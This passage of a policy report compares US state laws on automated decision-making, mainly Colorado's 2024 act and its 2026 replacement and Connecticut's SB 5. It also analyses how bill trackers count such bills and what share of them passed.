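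At the hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw fairly objects that this promise is not binding, but the statute's 60-day cure period gives companies some of the protection he wanted.

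Crenshaw also argued that a presumption in the draft about when a tool materially influences a decision went beyond the statute. The statute expressly lets the attorney general write presumptions on this point, so the dispute is over the scope of this one.

EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay made the opposite complaint. They called the draft a positive step but said companies could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. Without a duty of care, consumers' protection depends heavily on how the rules define influence and review.

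Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that the lawsuit might delay the new law, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the case was continuing. But SB 26-189 contains neither the duty to prevent disparate impact nor the diversity exemption that the Justice Department attacked. xAI would need a different argument to stop the new law, perhaps that the required notices are compelled speech.

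### Connecticut

Connecticut's SB 5 passed the Senate on April 21, 2026, and the House on May 1. The Senate vote was 32 to 4 and the House vote was 131 to 17, according to a newspaper story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on May 27, according to the state's bill history (Connecticut General Assembly, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026), though a law firm alert by Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) gives the date as May 29.

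SB 5 passed the Senate by the same margin as SB 2 had a year earlier. This time Lamont supported the bill, and his spokeswoman praised its "commonsense protections". Automated decisions were now a small part of a much larger bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* counts 39 sections, on subjects including companion chatbots, social media and whistleblowers at AI companies.

The sections on automated decisions cover employment only. For tools deployed on or after October 1, 2027, an employer must give a worker or applicant written notice before a decision in which the tool is a substantial factor. The notice must state the tool's purpose and trade name, the kinds and sources of personal data it uses, and how it will assess that data. The tool's developer must supply the information the employer needs, or can agree by contract to take over the employer's duties. The employer does not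 have to explain a rejection or hear an appeal. SB 2 would have required both, even after its sponsor removed the discrimination duties.

As Marmor and colleagues point out, SB 5 requires no risk assessment and does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination". But it amends the state's employment discrimination law. Under the text passed by the Connecticut General Assembly, an employer cannot cite its use of an automated tool as a defense, and a court may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. Employers are not required to test their tools, but those that expect to be sued now have a reason to do so.

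### The laws side by side

| Feature | Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Texas HB 149 (2025) | Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Connecticut SB 5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors covered | Eight | No list of sectors; insurers and banks have exceptions from the discrimination clause | Seven; legal services dropped out | Employment only |
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers | None | None | None |
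| Impact assessment | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Notice | Before the decision | Only from government agencies and health care providers, about AI use | Before the tool's use; a public posting is enough | Before the decision |
| Appeal | Human review where technically feasible | None | Human review where commercially reasonable | None |
| Liability for unintended disparate impact | Yes, if the company failed to use reasonable care | No; impact alone does not prove intent | None under the new duties; older discrimination laws still apply | None under the notice duties; older discrimination laws still apply |

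SB 26-189 comes closest to a Colorado-type law, lacking only a duty to prevent discrimination. It would be included in a tracker that covers every law regulating important decisions. Connecticut's law also lacks the duty to prevent discrimination, and its scope differs from that of a Colorado-type law.

### Similar duties through other routes

Some of the missing duties became law through amendments and regulations. In June 2025, the month SB 2 failed, Lamont signed SB 1295, which amended Connecticut's privacy law to require impact assessments when a company profiles people to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and to let consumers question the result. It does not protect job applicants, because the privacy law excludes people acting in an employment context. California's privacy agency completed rules in September 2025 that require risk assessments, notice before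 ADMT is used in decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education or health care, and in many cases a chance to opt out. The ADMT duties begin in January 2027 and apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so they would not cover a lender whose loan officer uses their own judgment to weigh each score. Utah's SB 226, also from 2025, uses "high-risk" differently, to describe conversations in which generative AI collects sensitive information and gives advice on matters such as health or money. Licensed professionals must disclose the AI in those conversations, but the law imposes no duty to prevent discrimination.

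## How many were introduced, and what share passed

State legislators introduced about two dozen bills like Colorado's in 2025 and enacted none of them. For 2024 through 2026, the share that passed is between zero and about one in five, depending on which bills are included and whether the Texas and Connecticut laws count as successes.

### From a thousand AI bills to two dozen

The largest totals include all bills related to AI. According to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), legislators had introduced 1,080 AI bills by the time most of that year's sessions ended, and less than 11 percent had become law. Of the bills introduced, 301 concerned deepfakes. Bills about private companies are also hard to count. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (2026) that the National Conference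 of State Legislatures tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025. Gluck and colleagues, working from an earlier version of the conference's list, classed only 295 as imposing obligations on industry.

Gluck and colleagues at FPF tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could directly or indirectly affect private companies. They left out bills that mention AI only in passing, change criminal law, or cover subjects such as elections and housing. They report that legislatures enacted 20 of the 210, or about 9 percent.

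The October 2025 report counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, even if the governor had not yet signed it. When the report came out, governors had signed 11 of the 20 enacted bills, and the other nine, from California and New York, were still unsigned. California's governor vetoed at least one of these nine, AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots (Engine, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, 2026).

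FPF's count of 20 enacted laws excludes those that deal solely with government use, but its count of 210 bills includes such measures. According to FPF, 76 percent of the 210 bills, or about 160, imposed obligations on industry. The enactment ratio is 12.5 percent if only those bills are counted in the total.

Of the 210 bills, 24 (11 percent) dealt with high-risk AI and automated decisions. Five passed at least one chamber: California's AB 1018 and SB 420, Connecticut's SB 2, New York's S 1169 and Virginia's HB 2094. The other 19 never moved past introduction. No state enacted a new stand-alone framework of this kind in 2025.

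A chart in the same report gives the category 11.7 percent, but it seems to count labels rather than bills. It gives finance 0.4 percent, which is less than one bill out of 210 (0.5 percent). The chart's percentages fit a total of about 239 labels, 28 of them for high-risk AI, presumably because some bills have more than one label. FPF also placed two 2025 laws in the high-risk AI category, Connecticut's SB 1295 and Utah's SB 226. Both amended existing laws and appear not to be among the 24.

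IAPP's rules are closer to the definition of a Colorado-type bill, because they exclude single-sector bills and bills about government agencies. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), updated on March 3, lists 20 pending or inactive entries coded for automated decisions, from ten states: California, Hawaii, Illinois, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Mexico, New York, Oklahoma, Vermont and Washington. The only signed law with that code is Colorado's 2024 act. IAPP coded Texas's HB 149 as covering AI systems in general, and Connecticut's SB 5, then still a bill, as covering generative and foundation models.

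An entry with the code is not necessarily a Colorado-type bill, because IAPP tracks duties to avoid discrimination in a separate column. The entries also differ widely in scope. IAPP marks eight of its 12 kinds of obligation for Colorado's act and only three for New Mexico's HB 28.

The chart combines a law signed in 2024 with bills that were mostly still pending in 2026, and it leaves out bills that failed in between, such as Virginia's HB 2094. It therefore doesn't show that one bill in 21 passed.

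Other counts of the 2025 bills are looser:

- Rogers (2025), writing for the tracking service BillTrack50, found the term "algorithmic discrimination" in 24 bills that March. His set included some bills about government agencies.
- KPMG's *State Series* (2025) reported "comprehensive" AI bills in nearly 20 states, with one enacted (Texas) and one vetoed (Virginia).
- MultiState wrote of "dozens" of bills based on the Colorado and Connecticut texts.
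- Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, also counted "dozens" of comprehensive algorithmic discrimination bills and reported that every one failed. States enacted 159 AI laws of other kinds that year.

For 2024, CBS News' *Colorado is first in nation to pass legislation tackling threat of AI* reported that one of seven such bills had passed. The total of seven looks low. Byte Back's *AI Legislation Update* (2024) was following eight bills in six states in early March, before Colorado's was filed. Rice and colleagues found the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" in at least seven proposals that year and "automated decision tool" or a similar term in at least ten. If no bill used both terms, there were at least 17 such bills, including Colorado's.

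### Bills that appear more than once

Legislators often file the same bill in both chambers. New York's S 1169, for example, has an Assembly companion, A 8884. IAPP lists such pairs as one entry, and counting each bill number separately would raise its total from 20 to 24. Counts from FPF, BillTrack50 and IAPP can therefore all come to 24, but this is a coincidence, and the sets of bills are different.

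Carry-over bills are a larger problem when adding up several years, because the same bill can be counted more than once. Most states run two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. At least seven of IAPP's 20 entries for 2026 were already in the 2025 work of Rogers or Gluck and colleagues, including Hawaii's SB 59, Illinois's SB 2203 and Oklahoma's HB 1916. Virginia's sessions begin in even-numbered years, so its HB 747 carried over from 2024 to 2025, as LexBlog reported.

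New York's Senate passed S 1169 in 2025 and again in 2026, according to Engine, so the bill could appear in both years' totals of bills that passed a chamber.

A sponsor can also start over with a new bill. Texas's HB 1709 and its replacement, HB 149, could count as one failure and one success, or as a single proposal that passed after a rewrite.

### Tracing copied text

Comparing the wording of bills would be a more objective way to build the list. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this for the ACLU and Brown University in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2025), though with different models. They collected 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C., and 240 from Congress. They searched for terms such as "automated decision systems" and filtered out bills that used the terms only in passing.

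They then split the bills into sentences and compared those of at least ten words with three model bills. The models came from the Lawyers' Committee, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) and, reportedly, the software company Workday. The similarity score for two sentences depended on the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" if at least ten of a model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

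Twelve bills matched the Lawyers' Committee model, nine matched Workday's and four matched ALEC's. Together these are at most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 percent. Matches with Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may partly explain the drop. Connecticut's SB 2 did not reach the threshold for a match with Workday's model, although an earlier investigation by The Record had found similarities.

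Pham and colleagues did not use Colorado's SB 24-205 as a model, so these low numbers don't show that copying from it was rare. A bill copied entirely from Colorado's would have registered only if it also resembled one of the three models they did use. They also cut 245 bills, each longer than 5,000 words, down to the passages around their keywords, leaving 23 percent of the text on average. This could hide matches in long bills like those at issue here.

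Applying the same method with Colorado's act as the model would produce a list that others could check. It would still miss bills that impose the same duties in different words, and someone would have to decide how much copying is enough for a bill to count.

### Which laws count as successes

Neither Texas's HB 149 nor Connecticut's SB 5 is a Colorado-type law, but KPMG counts HB 149 as a comprehensive law. This seems inconsistent with KPMG's own description of comprehensive laws, which centers on "high-risk" systems, because HB 149 has no such category.

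The case for counting Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, is stronger because it still covers important decisions in seven sectors. But counting it as well as the 2024 act would credit Colorado with two enacted bills, even though the second repeals the first.

Counting states avoids this problem. At least 14 have considered a bill of roughly this type since 2024: the ten on IAPP's chart plus Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Virginia. The true number is probably higher, given KPMG's figure of nearly 20 for 2025 alone, so the ratios by state in the table are upper limits.

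| Bills or states counted | What counts as enacted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All AI bills in 2025 (MultiState) | Any signed bill | Under 11% of 1,080 |
| Industry-related bills in 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) | Signed or awaiting signature | 20 of 210 (9.5%) |
| Only those with obligations on industry | Signed or awaiting signature | 20 of about 160 (12.5%) |
| Cross-sector discrimination bills in 2024 (CBS News) | Colorado's 2024 act | 1 of 7 (14%) |
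| High-risk AI bills in 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) | New stand-alone laws | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| The same, plus two amendments | Connecticut SB 1295 and Utah SB 226 | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| The same, plus Texas HB 149 | All three laws | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| States with a bill, 2024–2026 | Colorado's 2024 act | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| The same states | Colorado and Texas | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| The same states | Colorado, Texas and Connecticut SB 5 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
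| The same states | Colorado-type laws remaining after January 1, 2027 | 0 of 14 (0%) |
| The same states | The same, but accepting Colorado's replacement | 1 of 14 (7%) |

A repealed law should be included when measuring how often legislatures pass such bills, but not when counting the states that require companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in this way. No state will have such a requirement from January 1, 2027, when the repeal takes effect.

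### What zero out of 24 can show

Most AI bills fail, so the failure of all 24 of these bills does not by itself show that legislatures are especially unwilling to pass them.

If each of the 24 bills independently had the same chance *p* of becoming law, the chance that all of them would fail is (1 − *p*)^24. This is just under 5 percent when *p* is 12 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound on the underlying rate is about 12 percent, which is higher than the 9.5 percent for FPF's whole set. At that 9.5 percent rate, all 24 would fail about 9 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent standard, the failure of all 24 is, on its own, weak evidence that these bills do worse than others.

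This result depends on the comparison rate and the number of bills. At the 12.5 percent rate for bills that impose obligations on industry, the chance that all 24 bills would fail drops to 4 percent, or about 5 percent if the vetoed AB 1064 is not counted as a success. If "dozens" means 36 bills, the chance that all of them would fail at the original 9.5 percent rate is 3 percent.

Including 2024 further weakens the case that Colorado-type bills pass less often than AI bills overall. In *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) counted 17 enacted laws among about 112 relevant bills that year, or 15 percent. One in seven Colorado-type bills passed, which is about the same rate. If the Colorado-type bills in both years had passed at FPF's overall rates, there would still have been a 14 percent chance that no more than one became law.

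The contrast with some other subjects is much sharper. MultiState found that 68 of 301 deepfake bills, or 23 percent, became law in 2025. At that rate, the chance of 24 bills all failing would be about 0.2 percent. Health care bills passed less often, with 9 of 83, or 11 percent, becoming law. At that rate, the chance would be about 6 percent.

All these calculations assume that each bill's outcome is independent of the others, which is clearly wrong here. Companion bills usually succeed or fail together. New York has five of IAPP's 20 entries, and a legislature that passed one would have little reason to pass the other four. Bills in different states also faced many of the same opponents. Babwah Brennen and colleagues attribute the move away from algorithmic discrimination bills partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion efforts, which could affect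 many states at once.

When outcomes are linked like this, long runs of failure are more common than the formula predicts. If the 24 bills amounted to ten independent attempts, the chance of all failing would be 37 percent at FPF's 9.5 percent passage rate, and the upper bound would rise to 26 percent.

It is therefore better to count states than bills, and any comparison with other kinds of bills must also be by state. Legislators introduced chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, according to Engine. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that 14 states had enacted chatbot or similar laws by July 1, which is about 41 percent of 34. None of the ten states on IAPP's chart has enacted a Colorado-type bill. If each independently had a 41 percent chance of enacting one, the probability that none would do so is about 0.5 percent.

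This is better evidence than 0 of 24 that Colorado-type bills have had unusual trouble, but chatbots are a demanding comparison because they were the most active area of state AI regulation that year. States' decisions are also not fully independent. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws exempted child safety laws but not Colorado-type ones, and Babwah Brennen thinks the exemption may have made legislators less wary of acting on child safety.
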